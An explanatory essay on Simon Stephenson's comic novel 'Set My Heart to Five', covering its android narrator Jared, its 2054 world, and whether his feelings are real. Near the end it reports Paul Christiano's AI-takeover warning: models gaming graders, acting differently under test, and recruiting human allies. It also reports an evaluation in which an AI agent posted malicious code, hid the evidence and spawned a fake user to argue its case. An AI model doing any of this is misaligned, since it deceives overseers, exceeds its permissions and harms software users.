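# Simon Stephenson's "Set My Heart to Five": a comic novel about an android who learns to feel

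## What happens in the novel, and where did it come from?

*Set My Heart to Five* is a comic science-fiction novel by Simon Stephenson, a Scottish screenwriter and former doctor. It is set in the United States in 2054. The narrator, Jared, is a Michigan dentist and a "bot", the novel's word for an android with a human body and a biological computer for a brain. Bots do the work that humans no longer want, and the law forbids them to have feelings. When Jared begins to have them, he runs away to Los Angeles to write a film that will make humans think better of bots. Fourth Estate published the hardback in Britain on 28 May 2020, according to the bookseller Booktopia. Hanover Square Press published the book in the United States on 1 September, according to NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers advance copies.

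### Simon Stephenson and the origin of the idea

Stephenson comes from Edinburgh and worked in paediatrics for the National Health Service. He had gone into medicine because of the TV series *ER* and, according to the interview programme Writers' Voices, realised only later that the storytelling had drawn him rather than the hospital. He got out of medicine by writing *Frisco*, a script about a depressed doctor in need of a change. It came top of the Black List, the film industry's vote on its favourite unproduced screenplays, and led to a career in California that included two years at Pixar. On his website, Stephenson lists work on *Luca*, *Paddington 2* and *The Electrical Life of Louis Wain*.

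Stephenson's first book was a memoir, *Let Not the Waves of the Sea* (2011), about his brother Dominic, who died in the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He meant to follow it at once with a novel. In an essay for Terribleminds, the writer Chuck Wendig's blog, he recalls leaving his job and starting half a dozen novels, none of which got past a few chapters. He tried hypnosis, therapy and a writing residence in France. Looking back, he thinks the ideas were good, but the book about his brother had felt like the only important story he would ever have to tell. Six years after those attempts, on a Saturday afternoon in San Francisco's Marina District, he had an idea about an android who writes screenplays and knew he would finish this novel.

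The Pixar job had brought him to the city. In Maxwell's *Interview With an Author*, for the Los Angeles Public Library, Stephenson says that everybody he met in the Bay Area seemed to be working on "an apocalyptic-sounding start-up", which made him wonder about the future. Pixar, where he worked, was famous for making audiences cry. He told Suffolk Libraries that he therefore spent a lot of time thinking about the future and about how films generate emotion, both of which are relevant to a novel about a screenwriting android.

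The novel also had a more personal source, though Stephenson's accounts of it do not quite match. In Chez Maximka's *Set My Heart to Five by Simon Stephenson* (2021), a blog interview, he says he believed for a long time that the idea had simply popped into his head. Then a friend pointed out that an awkward android dentist who becomes a screenwriter is a lot like an awkward human doctor who becomes one. But in SYFY WIRE's *Set My Heart to Five*, an interview with an extract, he says Pixar had taught him to look out for stories with a deep personal connection, and that he felt as passionate about this one as about his brother's. Perhaps he felt the connection well before he could explain it.

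### The world of 2054

Stephenson told SYFY WIRE that dystopias slightly bored him because the times were already dystopian enough. He wanted to write about a future that has gone somewhat wrong, comically, but not as wrong as it could have, and he coined the word "misstopia" for it (the spelling varies between interviews). LeClaire (2020), in *Former Pixar Writer's Book Follows Michigan Android's Journey to Emotional Awakening*, an item for Detroit public radio, quotes him as wanting a "mildly more optimistic version of the future". Writing about the future had terrified him, so he kept to places he knew and altered them a little. Hollywood Boulevard is still a disappointing tourist trap, but the stars on its pavement are neon. New screenwriters still rent the pool houses of Echo Park, a district of Los Angeles, but the pools are empty.

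The largest change is the Great Crash, in which humans locked themselves out of the internet for good. In Big Issue North's *Author Q&A*, Stephenson explains that they forgot the names of their favourite teachers and first pets, which websites ask for when somebody has lost a password. The law tightly restricts androids, but they did not rebel at that time and had no part in the crash.

In *Set My Heart To Five*, a review for the Glasgow newspaper *The Herald*, Phelan mentions that the Great Crash brought down every aeroplane in the world. It also destroyed most films. Only those stored on physical film survived, chiefly the big studio pictures of the 1980s and 1990s, because they had many copies. James Cameron's *Titanic* is now regarded as an obscure art film. This is why an android in 2054 watches the films that Stephenson grew up on. People pay for their tickets in bitcoin, which exists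 only on computer networks, so the premise probably doesn't hold up to close scrutiny.

The moon is gone too, because Elon Musk incinerated it as a prank. Stephenson stresses that Musk meant no malice. He needed somebody to have blown up the moon by 2054 and asked himself which living person was most likely to do it. North Korea and New Zealand have also annihilated each other. When a reader of the Terribleminds essay asked how New Zealand had managed it, Stephenson said only that sheep were not the weapon of choice. Publishers Weekly's *Set My Heart to Five* (2020), an early review, mentions only the North Korean attack, but Stephenson and Phelan both describe mutual destruction.

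Humans in the novel have handed their most dangerous jobs to bots: fire-fighting, bomb disposal and professional American football. In Las Vegas, bots cloned from the DNA of the quarterback Tom Brady play the "Attrition Bowl", a game that never ends. Bots also do dentistry, because it is dull and because a patient's suffering will not distract a dentist who has no empathy.

If humans caused the Great Crash themselves, their strictness towards bots needs another explanation. The Bureau of Robotics, which polices bots, hunts any bot that shows feelings. The penalty is to have its mind wiped or its body incinerated. Stephenson's *Read an Excerpt From Set My Heart to Five* (2020), a chapter printed in the science-fiction magazine Reactor, hints at a reason. Jared's colleague Dr Glundenstein locks his door, starts a copy of *Blade Runner* and whispers that the film has been illegal "ever since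 the Bot Riots". Jared has many questions but doesn't ask them, because he knows Dr Glundenstein once threw a bucket of popcorn at people who talked in a cinema. The name could refer to bots rising against humans or to humans attacking bots. Phelan calls dentistry one of the few jobs that humans "now" trust to bots, which may mean that humans trusted them more in the past, although that fits poorly with a list that includes bomb disposal. So there has been some kind of violence involving bots, but nothing ties it to the Great Crash.

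### What a bot is made of

Bots have flesh bodies grown from human DNA. Jared's DNA came from two people, a fencer at the University of Illinois and a Swedish statistician. Both died in car accidents before he existed, and he cheerfully asks how else anyone would have obtained their DNA. His designers combined the two to give him hand-eye coordination, reliability, affability and "non-creative intelligence", though he later wants to write a screenplay. Jared must say he is a bot whenever he introduces himself. Library Journal's review, also titled *Set My Heart to Five*, attributes this to a society that regards bots as less than human.

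The person he calls his mother is Professor Diana Feng of the fictional National University of Shengdu, who engineered him but was not one of his two DNA donors. He has seen her once, on a stage in Detroit, on what he calls the greatest day of his life. He cannot remember a word of her speech, which he puts down to overheated circuits.

Stephenson had planned to teach himself programming and write one chapter of the novel in code. He gave that up, but learned that programmers sometimes copy code from one application into another. So in the novel, the software for biological androids like Jared began in domestic appliances, mainly the toaster. Jared is proud of this and calls the toaster his "noble forefather". The toasters Stephenson has owned mostly go up to five, so Jared says "set it to five" to express maximum enthusiasm. Stephenson originally planned to call the book *Set My Heart to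 10*, but lowered the number to make the toaster joke work. He denies any reference to *The Brave Little Toaster*, the 1987 animated film.

### The story

Jared practises at Ypsilanti Downtown Dentistry, in a small city west of Detroit. Dinh-McCrillis's (2020) review for the newsletter Shelf Awareness, *Set My Heart to Five*, places him in Detroit, but the Reactor chapter and LeClaire both place him in Ypsilanti. He takes the Automatic Bus to Detroit to see films. His only companions are a colleague named Angela; an animal called The Elton J. Rynearson Memorial Cat, with which he spends his weekends; and Dr Glundenstein, a human who once hoped to make films. Reviewers disagree about Dr Glundenstein's profession, with Dinh-McCrillis calling him a dentist and Library Journal a psychologist.

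The trouble starts when a number appears on Jared's internal display, counting down the teeth he still has to look at. Dr Glundenstein suspects depression and prescribes an old film, which makes Jared weep. Jared knows he ought to turn himself in to the Bureau of Robotics but decides he does not feel like it. Instead he goes to more films, sometimes three in a row, and looks up his reactions on a Feelings Wheel, a chart of named emotions.

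Jared is also learning screenwriting without quite noticing. Dr Glundenstein teaches him that a laser on the wall at the start of a film has to shoot somebody near the end, an update of Chekhov's rule about the gun. He also teaches him that a character who acts against everything the audience has seen of him will ruin the film. When Jared objects that humans are famously inconsistent, Dr Glundenstein answers that in films they have to be consistently inconsistent. He then sets out the single algorithm that he believes all films follow. Jared tries to list the exceptions and produces three blank lines. Dr Glundenstein credits evolution for the algorithm. His theory is that early humans had to learn never to give up the hunt for a buffalo, even with a broken leg, but also to be content if they came home with an elk. Jared next watches *Blade Runner*, which moves him more than anything he has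 seen. He starts to wonder whether there are other bots like him, and according to Phelan, the film inspires him to write one of his own.

A recall notice from the Bureau forces Jared to act. He faces an "imminent reset", according to the publisher's description reproduced on AbeBooks, which means he would be wiped. He heads west, hoping to make real connections, find Professor Feng and write his screenplay.

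Jared lives in Echo Park in Los Angeles, as Stephenson did when he first moved to the city. He looks for a job that will leave his days free and ends up washing dishes in a family Mexican restaurant. Stephenson did the same work in a seafood restaurant in North Carolina in the summer of 1998, during a break from medical school. He says he drew everything but the cuisine from life, including the waiters and bar staff who consider themselves a little above the kitchen staff. Jared takes no offence and regards this as another human hierarchy.

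Published accounts give less detail about the plot from this point. Jared falls in love, keeps ahead of his pursuers and learns how the film business treats writers. One lesson is a flow chart for producing a movie. Whether or not everything is going as well as it possibly can, the next step is to try replacing the writer. Stephenson told Big Issue North that this was a gross exaggeration, then added that it was probably fair comment. A critic quoted at length in Book Marks' digest of reviews also mentions a car chase and a "nefarious nemesis". Reviewers did not reveal the ending, and Publishers Weekly warns only that nothing goes as planned.

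### Jared as narrator

Stephenson had worked out most of the story and its structure before he began writing. He told Maxwell that the trial and error went into finding Jared's voice. In his *Guest Post* about the science fiction that influenced him, Stephenson suggests that a cross between Isaac Asimov and Terry Pratchett would be a little like this novel. As a boy who played a lot of chess, he loved Asimov's merciless logic, and much of the comedy comes from Jared applying that kind of logic to people. For instance, Jared describes a strip club as "an establishment where humans pay other humans bitcoin to sexually ...". Stephenson cut a scene in which Jared, with no thought for the lovers, is heartbroken by *Titanic* because human error had wrecked such a beautiful machine.

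Jared narrates in short sentences, many of them whole paragraphs and at least half of them exclamations. He explains his own puns and then laughs at them. He writes "10/10" when he is sure of something, "BTW" to introduce a fact about humans that any human would know, and "Humans! I cannot!" when their behaviour completely baffles him. He sets out evidence in lists and preferences as inequalities, with a greater-than sign between silence in cinemas and popcorn.

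Some scenes switch into screenplay format. Stephenson felt he could hardly tell the story of a screenwriter without it, and he disclaims credit for the device, pointing to Truman Capote and to a chapter of *Moby-Dick* laid out as a play. He told Chez Maximka that a novel's narrator can simply tell people things, while a screenwriter has to show them, which is hard with emotions. Phelan reports that Jared considers Albert Camus the greatest human author because he "writes like a bot", presumably a tribute to the flat, unexcited sentences of *The Stranger*.

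## How does Jared come to feel, and are his feelings real?

Jared's awakening begins one morning when he comes out of rest mode and finds the number 1,956,864 on his internal display. By the next day it has dropped by 416, the number of teeth he looks at in a working day if he sees thirteen patients with a full set each. Dinh-McCrillis reports that Jared tries rebooting himself and then visits his local robotics lab, but cannot find an explanation.

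Dividing 1,956,864 by 416 gives 4,704 working days, or a little over 18 years at five days a week. Rachel Hall says in a Goodreads review that Jared is due to retire in 2070, only 16 years after the novel is set. The two figures would agree if he worked six days a week and took three weeks off a year, but he spends his weekends with a cat, so this is probably a coincidence. Either way, he has learned how much dentistry he has left, not that he is about to die.

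Dr Glundenstein thinks that this knowledge has made Jared depressed. Jared considers the diagnosis illogical, because depression requires feelings and bots have none. Arguing can't settle the matter, because Dr Glundenstein takes the symptom as evidence of feelings, while Jared assumes from the start that he has none. So Dr Glundenstein proposes an experiment in which Jared will go to see an old Hollywood love story to find out whether it affects him.

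Stephenson told Big Issue North that old films prompted Jared's feelings "at least in part". If Dr Glundenstein is right that Jared was already depressed when he bought his ticket, the films can't be the whole cause. Stephenson's interviews don't explain how a bot designed to be incapable of feeling came to feel anything. LeClaire says only that it happens "in some mysterious way". Jared calls it a malfunction. In the chapter that Reactor printed, he hopes to meet another bot with the same fault so they can compare operating systems and look for the cause.

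### Tears at *Love Story*

The film is *Love Story*, Arthur Hiller's 1970 romance. Stephenson told SYFY WIRE, which printed the scene, that it was probably "one of the most emotionally manipulative movies out there". That makes it a sensible choice for the experiment, because a viewer who can be moved by any film will probably be moved by this one.

At the Grand Theater in Detroit, Jared sits as far as he can from the seven other customers. He has bought popcorn to look more human, and it tastes of recycled cardboard. He apparently begins to enjoy himself before the film starts. When the lights go down, the popcorn inexplicably tastes better and his small, worn seat feels more comfortable.

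He then summarises the plot as if for a report. He knows that Oliver and Jenny are in love because they give each other nicknames. Jenny develops cancer, and by his account her main symptom is looking ever more beautiful. After her death, Oliver tells his father that love means never having to say you're sorry. Jared objects that people could then treat anybody who loved them as badly as they liked. He never mentions being sad, but his shirt is soaked with tears when the lights come up.

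Jared looks for the source of the liquid. He hadn't bought a soda, he can see no leak in the ceiling, and the other customers were too far away and too lazy to have played a prank. He works out that the liquid must be his own tears, but a bot cries only when something physically hurts its eyes, such as a flying piece of wisdom tooth. Since nobody in the cinema had been drilling teeth, he concludes that the cleaners must have used a solvent that irritated his eyes. He estimates that he shed about 26 ml of tears, nearly two tablespoons, and infers that the solvent must have been powerful.

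Dinh-McCrillis writes that Jared can no longer deny his emotions once the film ends. In the scene itself, he denies them with some ingenuity.

The joke works as an argument because Jared's logic is sound. If only a physical irritant can make a bot cry, and a bot has cried, then there must have been an irritant. The mistake is in the premise, which he got from the people who built him. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the tears could not correct it. Let F stand for "Jared has feelings" and T for "Jared is in tears":

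P(F given T) = P(T given F) × P(F) ÷ P(T)

Jared starts with P(F), the probability that he has feelings, at zero. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so however much he cried, he could still have blamed a cleaning product. Suppose instead that he had allowed a 1% chance that he had feelings. Suppose also that a bot with feelings has an even chance of crying at *Love Story*, and that a cleaning product has a one in a thousand chance of making a bot without feelings cry as much as he did. With these invented figures, the probability that Jared has feelings rises from 1% to about 83%.

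Jared also had some evidence that the solvent didn't cause his tears. He sat through three previews in the same seat before *Love Story* and mentions no tears during them. Asking the other customers whether their eyes were wet would have helped less, since humans cry at *Love Story* anyway.

The short story *Fandom for Robots*, published in Uncanny Magazine, also uses this kind of joke. Its robot, Computron, has no emotion circuits and so supposedly can't feel frustrated that the next episode of a cartoon is a day away, yet it knows the wait to the millisecond.

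### What Jared's word is worth

Another reason Jared's denials are weak evidence is that he has no choice about making them. The novel's opening pages, which the books site BookTrib printed in *Set My Heart to Five by Simon Stephenson* (2020), include a speech that his programming makes him give to every human he meets. In it he calls himself "a mere bot" and says he has no feelings, nor anything else that might pass for a soul. He would say this whether or not it was true, so a listener can't learn from the speech whether he has feelings.

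But Jared's claims to have feelings are open to the same doubt. Just before the speech, he says that he is "sincerely pleased" to meet the reader. This may be a real feeling, revealed before he denies having any, or it may be programmed politeness. Stephenson (2020) explains in *Five Things I Learned Writing Set My Heart to Five* that Jared's makers programmed him to sound as reassuringly human as possible. His jokes also serve his programming. Humans tend to be sad when he tells them he can't feel, which he thinks is as confused as running a marathon because somebody else has no legs. But making humans sad goes against his core programming, so he cheers them up by calling himself a toaster with a heart. Even if Jared said he was in agony, a suspicious listener could attribute that to programming too.

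Better evidence comes from things his designers did not intend, such as his tears and the change in his dental practice. In the Reactor chapter, Jared describes how he starts to stay open at lunchtime. His patients' anecdotes, which he used to tolerate politely, now interest him, and he wants to know who is heading for a divorce. He used to prescribe painkillers according to an objective calculation of each patient's discomfort, but now he takes patients' word for what they feel and prescribes painkillers to those who ask.

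At some point it becomes easier to believe that Jared has feelings than that a single software fault explains the tears, the curiosity and the painkillers. A determined sceptic could still say that the fault changed his behaviour and that he felt nothing.

### The Feelings Wheel

Once Jared accepts that he has feelings, he needs to work out what they are. Dr Glundenstein gives him a Feelings Wheel, according to the publisher's description on Booktopia. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, says that many versions of the wheel exist and that any of them can be useful if it helps people reflect on their experiences. It also advises noticing physical signs, such as trembling. Jared does this without being told to, since he would like to ask another bot whether the thought of being wiped makes it tremble too.

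According to the wheel, most old films leave him "engaged", "excited" or "moved", but a few leave him "disappointed" or even "cheated". Stephenson told Chez Maximka that Jared's favourite emotion is schadenfreude, pleasure at other people's misfortunes.

Jared can use the wheel only to name a feeling he has already noticed, and he does not notice all of them. After *Blade Runner* he estimates that he has cried 67 ml, more than for *Love Story* and a film about a bank manager who escapes from prison (evidently *The Shawshank Redemption*) combined. He also realises that something was absent while he watched, and uses the wheel to identify it as loneliness. It had been with him so constantly since he began to feel that he hadn't known it was a feeling.

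Jared's loneliness puzzles him, because he understands loneliness as sadness at having no company, and he has Angela, Dr Glundenstein and the cat. At *Love Story*, he dismissed evidence that conflicted with what he believed about bots. This time he calls the loneliness "inexplicable" but accepts that he has it, which is a considerable advance.

Jared hasn't entirely stopped blaming solvents for tears, though. When the lights come on, Dr Glundenstein's eyes are red and he insists that he has not been crying. Jared believes him, since the film is surely not a tearjerker for humans, and presumes that some kind of solvent is to blame. A human can deny his feelings too, and Jared is no better at spotting this in someone else than in himself.

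### A feeling of his own

The Feelings Wheel is a chart of human emotions, and Jared mostly cries where a human would, so a reader could suspect that he is only copying the audience. The deleted *Titanic* scene, which Stephenson described to Maxwell, would have helped counter that suspicion because Jared mourns the ship rather than the lovers.

Jared's grief for the ship is harder to dismiss as imitation than grief for the lovers would be, because hardly anyone in the audience would have cried for the ship. It also suggests that a bot's feelings could be real without matching human ones, and that Jared might sympathize with other machines as readily as with people. Stephenson, who says he misses the scene a bit, told LeClaire that the novel is about having empathy for "people and things that aren't the same as us", which Jared would have shown in this scene.

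### Can he suffer?

Big Issue North asked Stephenson whether a bot that is grown from DNA and can think and feel is human. He answered with a line from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who wrote that what matters is not whether they can reason or talk, but "Can they suffer?" *Can They Suffer?* (2022), from 1000-Word Philosophy, explains that Bentham was writing about animals. Stephenson thinks the question probably applies to bots too, "because Jared certainly suffers in the book".

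If Jared can suffer, then what people do to him matters. He doesn't have to be human to deserve consideration, just as a horse doesn't. Neither his skill at dentistry nor his descent from a toaster affects whether he deserves it.

Philosophers still start from Bentham's line. Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics, who works on the minds of animals and machines, quoted it when the host of the podcast 80,000 Hours asked him why sentience matters. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In LSE's *Jonathan Birch interviews with Ed Winters (Earthling Ed)* (2026), Birch says that it includes positive states as well as suffering and is distinct from intelligence. Jared has positive states too. In his first happy days, he lists the smell of pine trees in the morning and a jingle about soup that he can adapt to fit almost any object or person.

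Bentham's question is about what matters, but it comes with no method for finding the answer. Stephenson can say that Jared "certainly" suffers because he made Jared up, but the characters in Ypsilanti can't know it that way. People have made serious mistakes about suffering even in their own species. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Birch treats the episode as a warning against overconfidence, because the practice turned out to be indefensible once scientists looked for evidence. The mistake took a long time to correct even though babies cry, and nobody responded to their crying by suggesting a solvent, as happens with Jared.

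Sentience is easily confused with feelings and with self-awareness. A feeling is a particular experience, such as Jared's loneliness, and sentience is the capacity to have such experiences. Self-awareness is the ability to think about oneself, including one's feelings. An animal might be in pain without ever reflecting that it is the one in pain.

Jared is self-aware from the start: he knows what he is, who designed him and how he strikes other people, and he can joke about all of it. During the story he gains feelings, or at least the knowledge that he has them. He may have been sentient for years before the time when he believes his feelings began. He saw Professor Feng before he saw *Love Story*, and the overheated circuits he blamed then are an explanation much like the solvent. The novel may therefore be less about a machine that starts to feel than about one that finds out it already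 does. Much of the comedy comes from the reader seeing what Jared is feeling well before he can.

### Why the novel can't settle the matter for machines

Jared narrates the novel himself, and first-person novels are "quite internal", as Stephenson told Chez Maximka. From the first page Jared comes across as pleased, proud or bamboozled, and readers don't usually ask whether a narrator has an inner life. Gabriela Pereira's podcast episode with Stephenson, *Voice, Emotion, and Metastory in a "Mistopia"*, covers why writing a character without feelings lets a writer explore feelings more. The first-person narration works well, but it means readers never have to judge from the outside whether Jared has feelings, as his patients would.

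Jared's body also makes the case easier. It is made of the same kinds of cells as a human body, needs food and oxygen, and can be injured or killed in the same ways, and his brain is biological too. Someone who believes only living things can feel could accept everything that happens to Jared and still insist that no program running on silicon chips will ever feel.

Present AI systems are programs of that sort. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no tear ducts, but it learned to write from a vast amount of human text, including many descriptions of sadness, so it could produce a moving account of grief by imitation. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at how a system works instead of relying on how it behaves. It uses scientific theories of consciousness to derive features that an assessor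 can look for. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when a central system with limited capacity broadcasts it to the rest of the mind, so the assessor would check whether the AI contains anything similar. Finding it would make consciousness more likely, but only to the extent that the theory is correct and that the right processing is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Jared's 26 ml of tears don't help answer whether processing alone is enough, because he has a human body.

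## Why do the novel's humans fear bots, and can a film change their minds?

### The ban on feeling

The law in 2054 treats a feeling in a bot as a malfunction. In Stephenson's chapter published by Reactor, Jared admits that a bot that notices a feeling ought to report itself to the Bureau of Robotics, but he declines to do so. The obvious weakness of this system is that only bots with feelings have anything to report, and those feelings may make them object to being wiped.

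The Bureau sends out recall notices. According to Rachel Hall's Goodreads review, Jared's is an appointment for a "Code 3", which means the Bureau will wipe and reprogramme him. Library Journal lists wiping and incineration as the risks for a bot that "openly exhibits" feelings, but Stephenson told Big Issue North that the Bureau summarily incinerates any bot showing any sign of emotion. Wiping would presumably make more sense for a dentist whose body still works, but Jared might not see much difference, because he would lose his memories either way. *Blade Runner* moves him so deeply partly because a dying android laments that his memories will vanish with him.

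If the Bureau punishes only the feelings a bot openly shows, a bot that hides its feelings is safer than a candid one. Over the years, such a rule would remove the honest bots, leaving those that lie well, which a nervous public would not want.

The Bureau doesn't seem very formidable. Jared says you would never catch Rick Deckard, the bot hunter in *Blade Runner*, wearing somebody else's shirt because he had spilled lunch on his own, as somebody at the Bureau presumably has. Another Goodreads reader, Eleanor, describes Jared's pursuer, Inspector Ryan Bridges, as an incompetent but dogged jobsworth, a British word for an official who hides behind the rules.

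The larger irony is that humans in the novel fear bots will kill them, yet their ban ensures that no bot can care whether they live. The lack of empathy that keeps a dentist's hand steady would also steady a murderer's. When Jared begins to feel, he becomes curious about his patients and more generous with painkillers.

The ban makes some sense, though. Empathy comes with other feelings, and Carolyn Walsh, also on Goodreads, lists vengefulness among Jared's. His feelings also lead him to break the law almost at once, when he doesn't turn himself in. Humans who give bots their dullest and most dangerous jobs have good reason to prefer bots that can't resent them. The ban might prevent a rebellion, but it can't protect people from a bot that harms them out of indifference.

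### What is on at the megaplex

In the scene that SYFY WIRE printed, Jared visits the Grand Theater for the first time and mistakes a preview for the film. In the preview, a kindly human finds a badly damaged bot, takes it home and nurses it back to health. As soon as the bot is well enough, it kills him and his entire family with lasers. Jared finds the story implausible but short. He goes out to tell the ticket-seller that the theater has shown the wrong film, and the ticket-seller explains that it was a preview. He returns to his seat and sees two more, both about bots murdering humans. Nobody else in the audience seems bothered.

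The man in the first preview dies because he was kind to a damaged bot, which seemed harmless until it recovered. A viewer who took the story seriously would leave a damaged bot where it lay, and would trust a grateful bot no more than a hostile one. This is a serious problem for Jared, because however well he behaved, such a viewer could always suppose that he was waiting for a chance to do harm.

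Killer-robot films also reach far more people than the films Jared loves. Stephenson told SYFY WIRE that the megaplexes of 2054 show giant killer-robot blockbusters to thousands of people, while Jared shares the Grand Theater with seven. He told LeClaire that mainstream cinema has become a single five-hour "extravaganza about killer robots". According to Walsh, the bots in these films shoot lasers from their eyes or drop nuclear weapons on cities from space.

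Yet people in Ypsilanti live calmly among bots. They let Jared drill their teeth, and his clinic becomes more popular as his behaviour changes. His colleague Angela loves killer-bot films and recommends them to patients when she thinks he is out of earshot. She apparently worries about being tactless but isn't afraid of him. The films may frighten people the way shark films do, without keeping them from the beach. But the hostility can become serious. Walsh describes a mob shouting "Burn the Bots!" near the place where Professor Feng is due to lecture.

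### The ban on *Blade Runner*

Jared admires only one film about bots, and humans aren't allowed to watch it. As Jared tells it, Deckard hunts four escaped androids until only their leader, Roy Batty, is left. Batty could let Deckard fall from a roof, but he pulls him up, makes a speech about his memories and dies. Deckard is so moved that he gives up hunting bots and runs away with one. Jared reasons that if Batty could change the mind of a ruthless bot hunter, the film could convince ordinary humans that a bot with feelings deserves a parade.

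Dr Glundenstein tells Jared that most humans have already seen the film. It was very popular, but it came out before bots existed, and audiences marvelled at the skill of the people who had made even a murderous android sympathetic. Jared concludes gloomily that a film about a killer bot convinces humans that all bots are killers, while a film about a compassionate bot convinces them that humans are even more remarkable than they had thought. Humans explain away the evidence to keep their opinion of bots, the same mistake Jared made when he blamed his tears on a solvent.

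Dr Glundenstein's answer doesn't quite settle the question, because those audiences had no bots, and people who had a bot for a dentist might react differently. Whoever banned the film must have thought it could still have some effect. Perhaps they worried that humans would sympathise with Batty, or that bots would imitate him, since the four androids murdered several people and stole a spaceship to escape dangerous and monotonous work. Jared's reaction would support the second worry, because he mentions the murders only in passing and says they were necessary. He later runs away from his own monotonous job to Los Angeles, where the film is set.

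### Jared's answer

Jared decides to write a film that will, as Stephenson told Big Issue North, "change the world for him and his kind". LeClaire describes the aim as winning the right to feel. According to Hall, Jared takes a screenwriting course at a community college in Los Angeles. He also reveres R. P. McWilliam's Twenty Golden Rules of Screenwriting. Eleanor quotes a rule that coincidences may only create obstacles for the hero, which Jared also applies to his own life.

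Even a film written by a bot would not overcome Dr Glundenstein's objection that audiences admire the maker. Phelan asks in his review who would take the credit if a robot made art, and finds Jared's answer in the novel, which is that humans would. They could praise Professor Feng for building such a talented machine. In any case, Jared is a fugitive and, as Walsh reports, has to pass as human, so the audience would take his screenplay for the work of another clever person.

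According to Walsh, the android comes top of his class and sells his script to a producer, who intends to have somebody else rewrite it as another killer-robot film. The flow chart that always ends in replacing the writer thus becomes part of the plot. If the script is a plea on behalf of bots, a new writer would probably remove that plea.

The producer can do this without hating bots, just by knowing what sells at the megaplex. Even if the Bureau lifted the ban on *Blade Runner*, Jared would still have trouble getting a sympathetic bot onto a screen.

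Stephenson is kinder to the industry when speaking for himself. He says he has had many wonderful experiences in it, that the best producers are true collaborators, and that a studio spending a lot of money will naturally want a say. His complaint is that treating the writer as disposable is a silly form of self-sabotage, because people can make a bad film from a great script, but he doesn't think anybody has ever made a great film from a bad one.

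### Witches, vampires and AI

Stephenson told Maxwell why he thinks real people tell so many stories about dangerous AI. In his view, evolution programmed humans to fear the unknown because the darkness around early humans contained predators. The world has since become safer, but our brains have not adapted, and we still need an outlet for the old fear. People directed it at the supernatural in the form of witches, then at disease in the form of vampires, and then at an unfamiliar ideology during the Cold War. He calls AI "simply the unknown bogeyman of our time".

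Dr Glundenstein, with his buffalo hunters, has a similar habit of mind.

The theory helps explain the films at the megaplex. People will pay to be frightened, and a monster is more frightening if nobody knows what it wants. The theory also explains why the monsters change while the plots stay similar. It fits the novel's bots less well, because they are familiar to humans. They put out fires and fill teeth, and if the Bot Riots were an uprising, the humans' fear has a basis in recent history.

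The theory doesn't show that AI is safe, because a fear can have an ancient cause and still be correct. Several of the theory's own examples involved real dangers. There were no witches with magic powers, but the predators in the dark were real, disease killed people whether or not they believed in vampires, and the Cold War involved thousands of nuclear weapons.

Stephenson also told Maxwell that stories of malevolent AI attacking innocent humans ring false, since humans are already destroying the planet themselves. He has a fair point that humans aren't innocent, but that is no reason to think AI won't do damage too.

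Some people fear AI because it might take control from humans. Paul Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that in a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance of this at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

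His argument starts with how the systems learn. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, and helping people is only one way to get it. Training may also reward any other way the model finds, such as misleading the grader. More capable models find more of these tricks, which are also harder for people to catch. Testing may not reveal the problem. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

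Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable.

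Someone could dispute several steps of this argument. One agent's misconduct in a test is a long way from a takeover, and the coin flip is Christiano's judgment rather than a measurement. But a critic would have to show that training doesn't reward cheating, or that people can detect it in time. Pointing to cavemen would not answer the argument, and unfamiliarity doesn't explain Christiano's fear of AI, since he helped invent the way companies train it.

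The Bureau of Robotics would not protect people from a system that cheats its graders, because the Bureau's test looks for feelings and a system can cheat without having any. The same test would fail Jared, who mostly wants company.

### One nice bot

Jared is good company, and readers who spend more than 400 pages with him will probably want him to escape. That is a reason to spare Jared, but it doesn't show how many other bots are like him. Stephenson chose to write about a harmless bot, just as whoever made the preview chose one with lasers, and neither choice is evidence about bots in general.

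Jared's method of persuasion would also work for a dangerous bot. Phelan admires the formulas and stratagems by which a story can "mine us for empathy". A bot that wanted power could learn those formulas at the same community college and write much the same script. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI system working against human control could recruit human allies, and from the Bureau's point of view Jared is doing just that. The reader knows only from Jared's narration that he is sincere.

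When Big Issue North asked Stephenson whether "real" humans should be afraid of bots, he said he didn't know, but he advised caution around medical students, who he says regularly kidnap Jeremy Bentham's preserved body from University College London.

### Films made by AI

In the same 2020 interview, Big Issue North asked whether robots would ever write screenplays, and whether the films would be any good. Stephenson suspected that AI-generated movies would not arrive "anytime soon", but admitted that this might be wishful thinking, because he wanted to go on paying his rent. As a viewer, he wants a story to both satisfy and surprise him. He spends his life struggling to combine the two, and he hoped there was no algorithm for it. Dr Glundenstein's algorithm would satisfy him but not surprise him, because the more films Jared watches, the more often he can predict what will happen.

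An AI-generated feature, *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, opened in Chinese cinemas about six years later, in October 2026. It cost about $1.5 million and had taken only around $180,000 by the Monday after its release, according to Ganglani's *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (2026). TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026) adds that ticket sales did not cover the cost of running the AI. Making the film still took nearly 100 people more than two years, according to The New Indian Express' *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026).

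Whether Stephenson was right depends on whether six years counts as "soon". The poor sales don't prove that an AI can't tell a satisfying and surprising story, since people also make plenty of flops without AI. Jared would have been more dismayed by the plot, in which an archaeologist has to save a future world that AI has enslaved.

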